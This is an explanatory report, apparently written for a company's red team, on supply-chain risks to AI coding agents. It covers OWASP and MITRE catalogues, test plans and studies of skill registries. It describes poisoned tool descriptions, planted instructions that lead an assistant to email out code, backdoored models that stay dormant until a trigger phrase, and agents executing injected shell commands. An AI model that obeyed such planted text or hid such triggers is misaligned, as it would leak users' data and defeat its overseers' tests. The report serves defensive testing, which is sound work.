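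In that edition, OWASP first advised companies to examine suppliers and their terms, use models only from sources they can verify, and check signatures and file hashes. It also advised them to keep an up-to-date inventory of components, scan for known flaws and replace outdated parts. OWASP recommended that a company red-team a third-party model before choosing it, particularly on its intended tasks, because someone can train a model to do well on published safety tests. Good public test scores from the small firm that retrained Marlow's model would therefore be weak evidence that the model is safe, so the red team should try it on Marlow's own coding tasks.

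HackerDNA points out that a back door can stay dormant until a particular phrase appears, so testing a model's behaviour gives only weak assurance that it has none. OWASP covers such back doors mainly under data and model poisoning, LLM05:2026. If the small firm had deliberately trained one into Marlow's model, LLM05 would cover what the firm did to the model, and LLM04 would cover how the model reached Marlow.

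Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten risks in rings. Attacks usually begin at entry points on the outside, pass through a ring of weaknesses that make them worse, and end in harm at the centre. According to the caption, some supply chain attacks cause harm directly. Eric says OWASP gives no example, but a model file that runs malicious code on loading seems to be one. Limiting the agent's tools would not stop it, because the code does its damage before the agent begins any task.

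### ASI04, the supply chain entry for agents

ASI04 also covers models and datasets, but adds parts that matter only once a model can act, including tools, tool servers, prompt templates, other agents and the registries that distribute them. OWASP emphasises that agents often assemble these parts while running. It describes this as a live supply chain, where someone has to monitor what the parts do as well as keep a list of approved ones.

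Several of its scenarios come from real events. In July 2025 someone inserted harmful instructions into the code of Amazon's Q coding assistant, and Amazon shipped them in a release of its extension for a popular code editor. OWASP also includes the imitation Postmark server and a compromised npm package that coding agents installed automatically, giving the attacker login keys. In a more speculative scenario, agents advertise their abilities to each other in short public descriptions. A malicious agent exaggerates what it can do, and other agents send it sensitive work.

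OWASP recommends many of the same defences for agents as for models, such as inventories, signatures and trusted sources. It extends them to prompts and tool definitions, which companies have seldom treated as software. Developers should keep these texts under version control, have a colleague review changes, and pin each approved text by its hash. Companies should recheck the hashes while the agent is running, confine sensitive agents to sandboxes, and have a kill switch that can disable a tool, prompt or connection everywhere at once.

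Marlow could easily pin its mail tool server. Its code tool server runs on the host's machines, so Marlow has no program file to pin. It could store a hash of the tool descriptions it receives and stop the assistant when they change, but the host could still change the program without changing the descriptions.

Signatures alone also don't rule out impostors, who can sign their own work. Marlow would need to decide in advance whose signatures to accept for each tool. The kill switch would help if that decision was wrong, because it could also disable copies already installed, which kept working in the Postmark case.

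### Where the two entries overlap, and a newer list for skills

Both entries apply to models, datasets and software packages, and a tester could reasonably file Marlow's 202 packages under either. The model file fits LLM04 best because that entry covers formats and adapters in detail. The tool servers belong under ASI04. The LLM list mentions malicious tools, but under excessive agency, where Eric found a compromised tool among the things that can trigger a harmful action. A company that asks for testing "against LLM04" alone could therefore get a careful examination of its model that leaves out its tool servers.

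Skills also fit ASI04, but OWASP now has an Agentic Skills Top 10. Mend.io summarises it as nine supply chain risks that the software industry has already solved and one new gap, and calls skills a dependency problem "without a lockfile". A lockfile records the exact version of every package a program uses, so that each installation gets the same versions. Marlow has this protection for its listed packages but not for the report skill, which updates automatically.

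"Solved" is too strong, because a remedy that works for packages does little for skills until the skill registries adopt it. A lockfile also wouldn't clarify the ambiguous instructions that Schmotz and colleagues tested, because it only keeps them the same in every installation.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP ordered earlier editions of the LLM list by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also counted incidents. ReversingLabs gives the fullest account of the method. OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, which are programs that read the records and sorted them by risk. The classifiers sorted 6,639 records (86%), and the remaining 1,075 had too little detail.

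The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight so that one unusual year of incidents could not override the judgement of hundreds of people. They say a one-quarter weight is enough for the incidents to move an entry by "a tier" when they differ widely from the vote.

The published accounts give these weights but no formula for combining the vote with the incidents. The result doesn't fit a weighted average of ranks, which would be the simplest formula. Voters ranked prompt injection first, but it ranked eleventh or lower in the incident record, so its average would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5 at best. Invicti reports that sensitive information disclosure had the same rank in the vote and the incident record. If that rank was second, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first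 place from prompt injection.

OWASP may have combined scores instead, which would preserve how far one entry scored above another. The following scores out of 100 are invented only to show how such a method could work.

| Risk | Invented vote score | Invented incident score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 95 | 5 | 72.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 60 | 71.25 |
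| Misinformation | 25 | 90 | 41.25 |
| Hidden context exposure | 40 | 20 | 35 |

In this example, prompt injection stays first despite having hardly any incidents, because voters prefer it so strongly. Misinformation passes hidden context exposure, which voters had placed above it. The same two things happen in the real ranking, where misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it was near the top in the incident record, although voters had put it near the bottom.

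The order of the top two risks could depend on the formula. With the invented scores, prompt injection leads by 1.25 points, but sensitive information disclosure would be first if the incidents counted for 30% instead of 25%. OWASP could show how much the real order depends on the weighting by publishing the scores and the rankings under several weightings.

### Whether prompt injection deserves first place

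OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would have dropped off the list if incidents alone had decided the ranking. It attributes the small number of public incidents to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

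Defences may be keeping the count low, just as vaccination keeps deaths from a disease low, and in that case it would be a mistake to abandon them. But OWASP also says that no reliable way to prevent prompt injection exists, and Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them. If the defences are that weak, it is odd that they keep the count so low.

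The two claims could both be true if companies limit the damage from attacks instead of preventing them. An agent might follow a planted instruction and try to send a file, but be blocked because it lacks permission. Nobody would report that to a public database. If this explanation is right, companies' private logs should contain many injections that fooled the model but achieved nothing.

Alternatively, practitioners may overrate the risk. Attackers may find older methods easier, and the ClawHub uploads offer some support for this, since most of them got users to install an ordinary password-stealing program. Voters may also have a commercial reason to rate the risk highly, because many of the people who know most about prompt injection sell protection against it. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson, who co-led the 2026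 edition, is also an executive at the security company Exabeam, and advises readers to keep both roles in mind. Such interests are a reason to want evidence besides the vote, though they don't make the voters wrong.

The count may also be low because of how OWASP counted. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in widely used products, so an attack on one company's private agent may never appear there. Also, when a planted instruction makes an agent leak customer records, a classifier could file the case under prompt injection, the cause, or under sensitive information disclosure, the result. If the classifiers tended to choose the result, prompt injection would look rare even if it were common.

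Researchers could check the counting problem with a fairly small study. People would label the cause and the result separately for a few hundred of the 6,639 records, without seeing the classifier's answers. If many of the disclosure cases began with an injection, that would be enough to explain the low count.

To tell whether defences are working or the risk is overrated, researchers would need to know how often attackers try. Companies that filter what their agents read could publish how many serious attempts they detect and how many get through. Many attempts and few successes would support OWASP, while few attempts would suggest that attackers aren't very interested. Filters miss some attacks, so researchers could also set up decoy agents with weak defences and fake company data to see how often attackers target them.

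A comparison between companies would be stronger still. If defences prevent injection incidents, companies with weak defences should have far more of them than well-defended companies whose agents have similar tools and exposure. If both groups have few, defences are probably not the reason incidents are rare. The comparison would have to include incidents that companies keep private, because well-defended companies may also be better at noticing and reporting attacks.

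Red-team results can only partly explain why the incident count is low. If testers regularly break into well-defended agents, the explanation is not that defenses block most attacks. Companies may still be containing the damage, attackers may not be trying, or nobody may be recording the attacks.

Until someone collects this evidence, the incident data doesn't support strong claims in either direction. Invicti writes that low counts mean the defences are working, which assumes the point in dispute. Citadelo writes that attacks on systems in real use are becoming "increasingly rare", but a low total doesn't show whether attacks are rising or falling. OWASP trusts the record more for misinformation, treating its high count as a warning that voters had underestimated the risk. But that count could be inflated, because a chatbot's embarrassing mistakes are easy to notice and report.

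A red team planning a supply chain test does not need to settle the dispute. Planted tool descriptions fall under both risks, so the team has to test for them whichever entry ranks higher. The rankings also describe LLM applications in general, so Marlow's own inventory is a better guide to what to test first.

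## Other catalogues, and how a catalogue becomes a test plan

The OWASP lists rank risks, which helps Marlow's red team decide which risks to focus on. To test for a risk, the team also needs to know what an attacker would do and which mistakes in the software would let the attack work. Other published catalogues cover both.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains two other catalogues. MITRE ATLAS (2026) catalogues what attackers do to AI systems, and CWE lists the types of flaw they exploit. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, classifies attacks on machine learning. Microsoft's AI red team has published a taxonomy of the ways agents fail.

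| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Edition | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does, such as publishing a poisoned tool | 2026.07; MITRE updates it monthly | Planning an attack from beginning to end |
| NIST taxonomy | A class of attack, sorted by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge | March 2025 | Stating what the attacker in a test can do |
| Microsoft taxonomy | A way an agent can fail, through an attack or by accident | First published in April 2025 | Discussing with designers what could go wrong |
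| CWE | A type of mistake in a program's design or code | MITRE updates it several times a year | Explaining to a developer what to fix |

NIST (2026) still listed the March 2025 edition of its taxonomy in January 2026. ATLAS and CWE change often enough that a test report should state which version the testers used.

Suppose an attacker wrote Marlow's cloud price skill and planted instructions in the price list that make the assistant email Marlow's code to the attacker. In ATLAS this is a sequence of techniques, from publishing a poisoned tool to stealing data. In NIST's taxonomy it is indirect prompt injection by an outsider who wants to violate Marlow's privacy. Microsoft calls it cross-domain prompt injection. The closest CWE is probably CWE-1427, which MITRE added in 2024 for software that builds prompts from outside text without separating it from the developer's instructions.

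### Attack techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE groups the techniques in ATLAS under 16 tactics, which are attackers' aims, such as getting into a system, stealing passwords or moving from one machine to another. The techniques under each tactic are ways of achieving that aim.

One technique, AI supply chain compromise, has separate entries for software, data, models, container registries (sites that store ready-to-run programs) and, since 30 March 2026, agent tools. The agent tools entry covers malicious descriptions, hidden code and harmful responses that a tool returns while running. MITRE counts skills among the ways a poisoned tool can reach a victim, so Marlow's price list belongs under this entry.

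A red team can trace the fake Postmark server attack through ATLAS to find places to test. ATLAS has one entry for publishing a malicious tool on a registry, which MITRE D3FEND reproduces as *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, and another for a victim's use of the tool. Marlow's team could test whether a developer's machine would install an imitation and, separately, whether an installed imitation could send mail to an unknown address. If the imitation can be installed but can't send the mail, Marlow has a problem with what its machines install, but no mail has leaked yet.

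MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence for them, using three grades defined in MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. MITRE grades compromise through agent tools as realized, but compromise through a container registry as only demonstrated.

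A team short of time could begin with the realized techniques. One incident is enough for that grade, so it doesn't show how common a technique is. The grade can also go out of date quickly. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tool*, a third-party copy of the ATLAS entry, includes a demonstration dated 26 January 2026, in which a researcher put a harmless but poisoned skill on OpenClaw's registry. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours. Attackers began uploading malicious skills to the same registry the next day.

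The case studies in ATLAS need checking too. In PromptRiskDB's copy of the Postmark case, the attacker waited until the package was popular, with over 1,000 downloads a week, before altering it. That doesn't fit ThaiCERT's dates.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped add or expand more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS. The project also began writing playbooks, which are scripts that let a company imitate an attack on its own systems. The only scenario the paper names is prompt injection against a company chatbot, so Marlow's team should expect to write its own supply chain tests.

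Teams may also need ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques among the October 2026 additions, so the division between the two catalogues is now less clear.

### The NIST and Microsoft taxonomies

NIST's taxonomy is most useful for describing the attacker. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by the property the attacker wants to violate (availability, integrity or privacy), what they can reach, and how much they know about the system. Two tests of Marlow's assistant could look alike and differ in all three. A stranger who edits the price list may not know which model will read it, while an employee of the firm that retrained the model knows it well and could have changed its behaviour in training.

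The 2025 edition added material on agents and supply chain attacks, and an index that Vassilev says lets people refer precisely to individual attacks and defences. The taxonomy pairs each category of attack with defences and their limitations. A team can base tests on those limitations, because a company that relies on a defence should know where that defence is likely to fail.

Microsoft's taxonomy classifies failures by what goes wrong in the agent. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures that are new with agents from those that existed in earlier AI systems. Its worked example is an email assistant whose memory an attacker corrupts by sending it a message. The taxonomy also includes failures with no attacker, such as an agent misinterpreting its instructions.

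That breadth helps when a company is designing an agent, but it can mix unrelated failures into a supply chain test. If Marlow's assistant deletes a folder because it misunderstood a developer, that is a real failure, but Marlow learns nothing about its suppliers from it. The team should record such failures separately.

### The study of 295 security advisories

GitHub publishes security advisories, records of flaws in open-source packages. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms related to language models. They found 295 advisories, covering 133 packages. They judged that 84 of the packages were built around language models and that another 16 often supported them.

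They drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 advisories about those 100 packages. Two researchers independently gave each advisory one or more labels from OWASP's 2025 list, then discussed and settled their differences. Before that discussion, their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The mistakes were familiar, and Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of a new type of coding flaw specific to language models. Across all 295 advisories, code injection (CWE-94) appeared 24 times, and command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) appeared 22 times each. Unsafe deserialization means loading saved data in a way that can run code hidden inside it, which is the danger with pickle model files.

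Their method was unlikely to find one, however, because every CWE label comes from an existing list, and a new kind of mistake would probably be filed under the nearest old label. CWE includes some types written for language models, such as CWE-1427, but none is among the study's ten most common. Such flaws may be rare in published packages, or the people who file advisories may choose the labels they already know.

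The OWASP labels showed how the flaws combined, which the CWE labels could not. Supply chain applied to 44 of the 100 advisories, excessive agency to 20 and prompt injection to 18, and 37 advisories had more than one label. Supply chain and excessive agency occurred together 12 times, prompt injection and excessive agency 10 times, and prompt injection and supply chain 6 times. In one case, an attacker's text influenced what the model passed to a tool, and the program sent the result on to be run without any check.

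The sample covers 100 of 260 advisories, so chance alone could move the figure of 44 by about eight points either way. The meaning of the label matters more, because every advisory in the sample concerns a package that other people install, and a strict reader could have applied "supply chain" to all 100. The combinations are better evidence because they describe how an attack would work, not just where the software came from.

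Red teams benefit from labelling each finding from both kinds of catalogue. Suppose Marlow's mail tool server runs text from the model as a system command. The server's developer can use the CWE label, CWE-78, to find the faulty code. The OWASP label, excessive agency, gives Marlow a reason to ask why a program that sends email can run commands at all. If the developer fixes the code but Marlow leaves the permission in place, the next flaw in the server could be just as damaging.

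### From a catalogue entry to a test

"Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities" is too broad to test. To turn it into a test, the team has to specify the risk, the component that carries it, the attacker's position, an observable failure and a pass condition. Much of this is already in the inventory. The "update route" column shows who could change a component, which gives the attacker's position, and the "permissions" column shows how bad the result could be.

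Marlow's inventory has nine rows and OWASP's agent list has ten entries, which makes 90 possible pairs, and ATLAS would add more. Many of these pairs don't need testing. For example, insecure communication between agents hardly matters to a company with one assistant. The following three tests are worth keeping.

| Component | Risk | Attacker's position | Observable failure | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
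| Cloud price skill | Goal hijack through the supply chain (ASI01, ASI04, CWE-1427) | Controls the price list, but nothing on Marlow's machines | The assistant sends out code, or sends an email the developer didn't request | Nothing gets out in any of the agreed number of runs |
| Mail tool server | Malicious update (ASI04, CWE-829) | Can publish a new version of the package on npm | A developer's machine starts a version that nobody at Marlow has approved | Every machine keeps running the approved version |
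| Model file | Harmful content in the file (LLM04:2026, CWE-502) | Can alter the file before Marlow downloads it | Loading the file starts another program or contacts an outside address, or the file adds unapproved text to prompts | Marlow's checks reject an altered test file, and the real file does none of these things |

CWE-829 is the type for software that includes code from a source outside its owner's control.

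The attacker's position determines where the tester should plant the instruction in the first test. The author of the price skill can't write to the assistant's own standing instructions. If a tester planted the instruction there, the assistant might well obey it, but the result wouldn't show whether it would obey the same instruction in the price list.

The failure also has to be visible in a log. If it were defined as "the assistant behaves unsafely", the testers and Marlow would argue afterwards about what counts. To avoid similar disputes, Marlow should agree on the pass condition before the test, because a company that has just seen a bad result will be tempted to call it acceptable.

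In the price list test, the team should record for each run whether the assistant tried to send the code and whether it succeeded. If it tries in half the runs and Marlow's mail controls stop it every time, the test passes. But Marlow then knows it depends entirely on those controls and should be careful about changing them.

The mail server test needs far fewer runs. A machine either fetches the newest version at startup or it doesn't, so one trial for each way Marlow sets up its machines is probably enough. The team can already predict from the inventory that Marlow will fail the test.

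The unapproved text in the third test is based on MITRE ATLAS. Model files often include a chat template, a short piece of text and logic that arranges messages into the model's input format. According to the ATLAS entry on unsafe AI artifacts, which MITRE revised in July 2026, someone can use a template to change the model's input or how an agent acts. The software supports templates on purpose, so this attack doesn't require a coding flaw, and a scan for hidden programs could miss it. Marlow's team would have to read the template and compare it with a trusted one.

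None of these tests covers an attack that takes days. Chu sorts attacks by how long they take and which part of the system they affect, and found no published benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions or wait for a trigger. One person did all the sorting, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the gap matters for Marlow because its assistant writes documentation that it later reads. The plan should include a test in which a planted sentence enters that documentation in one session and the team looks for its effects in a later one.

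### Choosing a method for each layer

A test plan also has to specify how the team will look for each failure. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, June 2026) proposes choosing the method by layer. The paper describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source testing tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent.

| Layer | Example of a weakness | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that anyone on the network can use | Fixed rules that recognise known software and known flaws |
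| Protocol and tools | A tool server that runs commands it shouldn't | A language model that reads the code and descriptions |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that reveals passwords when someone asks cleverly | A language model that holds long conversations with the running agent |
| Model | A model that gives dangerous instructions when a request is disguised | Many disguised requests, with another model judging the answers |

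A fixed rule can establish that a server is running a version with a known flaw, and it will give the same answer each time. Whether an agent is open to persuasion depends on what it does in conversation, so no fixed rule can decide that. Using a language model to check version numbers would also be a mistake, because it would give up the reliability of a rule.

According to the Tencent team, many AI projects use build numbers or a moving "latest" label instead of ordinary version numbers, so a conventional scanner can't always tell whether the installed copy is older than the fix. AI-Infra-Guard therefore distinguishes findings it has verified from those it bases on a version number or only infers. Marlow should ask for that distinction in any scan report, because a long list of inferred flaws can look more serious than a short list of verified ones.

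Yang and colleagues at Tencent also write that the worst risks in AI software are seldom the injection flaws that web scanners look for. This seems to conflict with Shifat and colleagues, who found injection flaws more often than anything else. Both could be right, because an advisory records a mistake in a package, while a server without a password is often a mistake by the company that set it up, and nobody would publish an advisory for that. A red team needs to look for both kinds of mistake.

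The layers don't fit Marlow's plan perfectly. The model layer tests whether people can talk a model out of its safety rules, not whether a downloaded file is malicious. The price list attack also crosses several layers. The Tencent team audits both skills and tool servers by having a language model read them. This could find a skill that fetches outside instructions, but Marlow would still have to run the whole assistant to learn whether the code gets out.

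### The red-teaming guides and the trouble with checklists

Two security organisations have published guides to red teaming as a whole. OWASP's GenAI Red Teaming Guide, from January 2025, divides testing into the model, its implementation, the surrounding system and behaviour while running. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide in May 2025. The second guide is closer to Marlow's needs because it gives testing steps for 12 kinds of threat to agents, including attacks on the supply chain and dependencies. Both guides came out before Anthropic opened its skill format to everyone, so Marlow's team would have to adapt their advice to skills.

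Critics of such guides object that testers who work through a list find only what is on it. The history of ATLAS partly supports this objection. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a poisoned tool description in April 2025, and the Postmark imitation followed in September, but MITRE did not add a supply chain entry for agent tools until March 2026. In the meantime, a team that tested only against ATLAS's supply chain entries could have reported full coverage without checking a single tool server. Monthly releases should shorten the delay, but MITRE still can't catalogue an attack until someone discovers it.

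Lists also encourage testers to check items one at a time. Shifat and colleagues found that more than a third of the advisories they labelled involved several risks, and a tester who checks each risk separately could miss the combination.

Under OWASP's guide, the team starts with the particular application by working out who might attack it, breaking its design into components and setting the scope by risk. The team then uses the catalogue as a source of ideas and a check for omissions. The Cloud Security Alliance's guide covers combinations of weaknesses by devoting one of its 12 categories to the chain of effects that follows when an attacker compromises an agent, so testers have to trace how far the damage spreads.

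This is a good answer to lazy testing, but it doesn't remove the problem, because the people who work out the threats have read the same catalogues and will tend to think of the same attacks. Dropping the catalogues would probably be worse, though. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce security to a "checkbox exercise", the same fault that critics find in catalogues.

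A buyer can check whether the objection applies to a particular test. Marlow could reserve a fifth of the testing days for work without a list, and ask the team to mark which findings came from those days. If the unscripted days produce serious findings that the planned tests missed, the plan was too narrow and Marlow should extend it. If they produce nothing, that is mild evidence that the plan was broad enough, or that the testers had run out of ideas. Marlow could find out which by giving the same number of days to someone who hasn't seen the plan.

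## Checking skills, tool servers and packages before the agent loads them

Marlow's red team can check most of the parts in its inventory without running the assistant. These checks are easy enough to repeat whenever a part changes, and they can stop a bad part before it reaches a developer's machine. But scanners can miss problems and raise false alarms, so an alert is only a reason to look more closely. How far the team can trust a scanner depends on its precision, the share of its alerts that are real problems, and its recall, the share of real problems that it finds.

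### Five kinds of check

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matching dependencies against known flaws | Package versions with a published flaw | Flaws nobody has reported; whether the program uses the flawed code |
| Tracing data through code | Routes from outside input to a dangerous operation | Code in languages the tool doesn't cover; harmful instructions |
| Reading instructions | Risky commands, hidden text, requests that don't fit the stated purpose | Text stored elsewhere; harm that depends on company policy |
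| Running the part in isolation | Files it opens, addresses it contacts, data it sends | Anything it doesn't do during the run |
| Pinning versions | Any later change to an approved file | Problems in the approved version; changes on someone else's server |

A scanner needs a usable list of a component's packages and their versions to match them against known flaws. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill registry. Their scanner could use the package lists in only 3,188 of them. Most of the others name no packages, but 2,966 name npm packages without including the lockfile that the scanner required.

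A data-tracing tool follows outside input from where it enters a program to dangerous operations, such as running a system command, and raises an alert if nothing on the way makes the input safe. In Marlow's mail tool server, the subject line of each email comes from the assistant, so the tool should raise an alert if the server's code puts that line into a system command. Coverage depends on the programming language. Li and colleagues traced Python and JavaScript, although 6,861 of the skills also included shell scripts.

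Instructions need a separate check, because a harmful sentence isn't a software flaw. A scanner can search for suspicious phrases, but it may also flag harmless warnings, which often contain the dangerous command they warn against. A language model can judge whether the instructions fit the skill's stated purpose, but an attacker may have written them to fool it. Yang and colleagues at Tencent therefore built their auditing tool to treat every file it examines as untrusted. The tool can audit a tool server by reading its source code or by connecting to it while it runs. Marlow could use either method on its mail tool server, but would need a live connection to audit the code tool server, which runs on the host's machines.

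To check a component by running it, testers put it in a sandbox with fake passwords and record what it does. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two other registries in January 2026. An initial scan with pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. They ran each flagged skill several times in a container, with a limit of 60 seconds, and 762 did something suspicious. Two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious, and the registries removed all 157. The initial scan alone would have left testers with 4,287 alerts, fewer than 4% of which led to a confirmed case.

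The short runs also missed attacks. The reviewers examined 413 of the 4,130 skills that were flagged but not confirmed as malicious, and found that 1.9% contained attacks that needed more than one session to work. If that share holds across all 4,130, about 78 of them were malicious, in addition to the 157 already confirmed. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that waits for a condition that never arose during the run. Such code may be harmless, but a one-minute run in a container can't show whether it is.

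Pinning gives a company time to examine each new version, but it also preserves the flaws in the old one. Li and colleagues traced the origin of 1,350 pinned Python package versions with known flaws. Five skill authors had pinned 85.8% of them, because they had copied complete package lists from their own computers into their skills. Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws that could be rechecked were still there. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the flawed package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version. Marlow should therefore compare its pinned versions with newly published flaws every week or so, and make someone responsible for acting on the matches.

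### The study of all 48,682 skills on ClawHub

The study by Li and colleagues examines skills whose authors are honest but make mistakes. In its scenario, the attacker controls only something the agent reads, and can't change the skill, the model or the user's request. For example, a travel skill might take a destination from an approval email and put it into a system command. If the skill's author forgot to check the destination, whoever wrote the email could run a command on the user's computer.

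The researchers copied the registry in March 2026, when 44.3% of its skills contained code. They ran four automatic checks on every skill, looking for known flaws in packages, routes from the agent's input to dangerous operations, risky installation commands in the instructions, and passwords or keys that the skill prints. Anything a skill prints enters the agent's context, where a later prompt injection could extract it.

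One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 flagged cases by hand. A second researcher independently labelled a sample of 150 cases from each check, and later all 848 cases of dangerous code. The work took about two person-months.

| What the check flagged | Flagged | Confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky command under an installation heading | 202 | 192 | 95.0% |
| The same kind of command anywhere in the instructions | 727 | 445 | 61.2% |
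| Known flaw in a package that the skill really uses | 1,419 | 627 | 44.2% |
| Route from the agent's input to a dangerous operation | 848 | 315 | 37.1% |
| Printed password or key | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |

Suppose Marlow checked for installation commands and printed passwords, and each check produced 1,000 alerts. At the precisions in the top and bottom rows, 950 of the installation command alerts would be real, compared with only 51 of the password alerts. If a reviewer took ten minutes per alert, finding each real installation command would take about 11 minutes on average, and each real password leak more than three hours.

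The researchers used a strict password check, which saved a great deal of reviewing but probably missed most of the leaks. Their tool flagged 2,511 skills, and they fully reviewed only the 433 with signs of a password or key close to the line that prints. In a random sample of 100 from the 2,075 skills without such signs, 6 leaked a real secret, which suggests about 125 leaks in that group.

Li and colleagues also tried to replace the human reviewer with a language model. On the 848 cases of dangerous code, one version found 90.5% of the real flaws with a precision of 60.0%, or about 285 real flaws found, 30 missed and 190 false alarms. A model like this could help Marlow decide which alerts to read first, but Marlow shouldn't let it dismiss alerts without human review.

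### Known flaws that an attacker can't reach

The scanner could determine package versions for 3,128 skills. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%, or 3.2% of the registry) used a version with a known flaw. Most of their authors could have avoided the problem, because in 78.3% of these skills at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill, and a corrected version nearly always existed. The scanner guessed some versions because the author had named a package without one. If only versions that authors had pinned are counted, the share with an already public flaw falls to 57.1%.

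A skill can include a flawed package without being open to attack. Security researchers use "reachability" to mean whether input that an attacker can influence reaches the flawed code. Li and colleagues first checked whether each skill used the flawed package when it ran. In about three quarters of the 21,012 pairings of a skill with a known flaw, it didn't, because the package was there for development or testing, or was listed but not used by any code. They then identified the function that each flaw affects and checked whether the agent's input could reach it. It could in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%).

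Even those 47 were mostly not very dangerous. In 15, the flaw leaks a password only if the user's machine has a particular settings file. Only five had a more serious flaw, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

Flaws in the skill authors' own code were much easier to reach than flaws in packages. The researchers built a test harness that feeds a harmless marker into a skill and records whether the marker gets through. With it, they exploited 21 of 22 flaws in authors' own code and none of 14 flaws in packages. A skill's own script receives the agent's input directly, but that input usually doesn't reach the flawed function in a package.

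The researchers picked these cases to cover different types of flaw, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate for all 315 confirmed skills. The harness also delivers the input straight to the skill, which a real agent might not do. Still, the contrast is large enough that Marlow should look at an alert about the database skill's own script before an alert about one of its old packages.

Marlow should not use reachability to dismiss an alert that a package is malicious, because malicious code can run as soon as someone installs or loads the package, even if the agent's input never reaches it. Li and colleagues excluded three advisories about malicious releases from their reachability review.

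### What happened with a live agent

Li and colleagues tested what an agent would pass on in practice, using a random sample of 200 skills that the code check had flagged, excluding those used in the harness. They gave GPT-4o-mini a tool for running commands and had it process outside content that contained a harmless planted command. Each skill had six trials, and in three of them the content also included an instruction to pass the text on unchanged.

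The agent executed the planted command with 97 of the 200 skills (48.5% of skills, not of attempts). With 95 of the 97, the command ran before the skill started, because the agent had copied the planted text into its own command line and the shell, the program that runs commands, executed it. The skill's code made no difference. The reviewers had already judged 56 of the 97 skills to be false alarms.

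The researchers then repeated the 97 cases with a tool that starts a program directly, so that planted text arrives as plain text. This time the command ran with only 10 skills (5.0% of the sample), all of which the reviewers had confirmed as flawed. In these cases, the attack reached a flaw in the skill itself. The true figure may be higher, because missing software stopped another 18 skills from running properly and the researchers did not retry them.

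A perfect review of every skill would therefore have left most of this danger in place. If Marlow's assistant passes text through a shell, Marlow can close that route for all five skills at once by changing the assistant's tool. The planted command reached the flaw in only 10 of the 70 sampled skills with a confirmed flaw, but the confirmed flaws are still worth fixing because a different agent or a more complete installation might reach others.

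### Limits of the ClawHub study

The study excludes deliberately malicious skills, so its figures are of little use for judging campaigns like the one that hit ClawHub in January 2026. It counted a skill as malware if the skill showed at least two of eight signs, such as hidden text or impersonation of a well-known tool. None of the 315 skills with a confirmed code flaw met that test.

The 48.5% could also be quite different for an agent that a company would use today, because the study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and current agents run on much more capable ones. The larger GPT-4o refused planted text that was recognisably code, but the researchers tried it on only five skills. They argue that the route through the shell depends more on the agent's tools than on its model. That is reasonable, but a model that declines to copy the text also blocks that route.

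The confirmed counts also depend on judgement. On the 848 code cases, the two reviewers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether the agent or the person running the skill controls a setting. The counts are probably too low, because the researchers estimate that their first filter kept about 89% of the flawed skills. When they extended the filter to two file types it had not covered, they confirmed 32 more, bringing the total to 347.

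### Why 26.1% and 49.6% are not comparable

The claim that a quarter of skills are vulnerable comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 42,447 skills and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not in English and skills whose source had disappeared. Their scanner found at least one weakness in 8,126 of these, or 26.1%. The two studies' percentages measure different things, so they don't show that skills became twice as dangerous.

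| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 26.1% | 49.6% |
| Share of what | All 31,132 skills analysed | The 3,128 skills with package versions the scanner could determine |
| What counts | Any of 14 risky patterns, from carelessness to malice | A package version with a published flaw |
| Source of the skills | Two other registries, December 2025 | ClawHub, March 2026 |
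| Human checking | A sample of 200 skills | Every case flagged by the four main checks |

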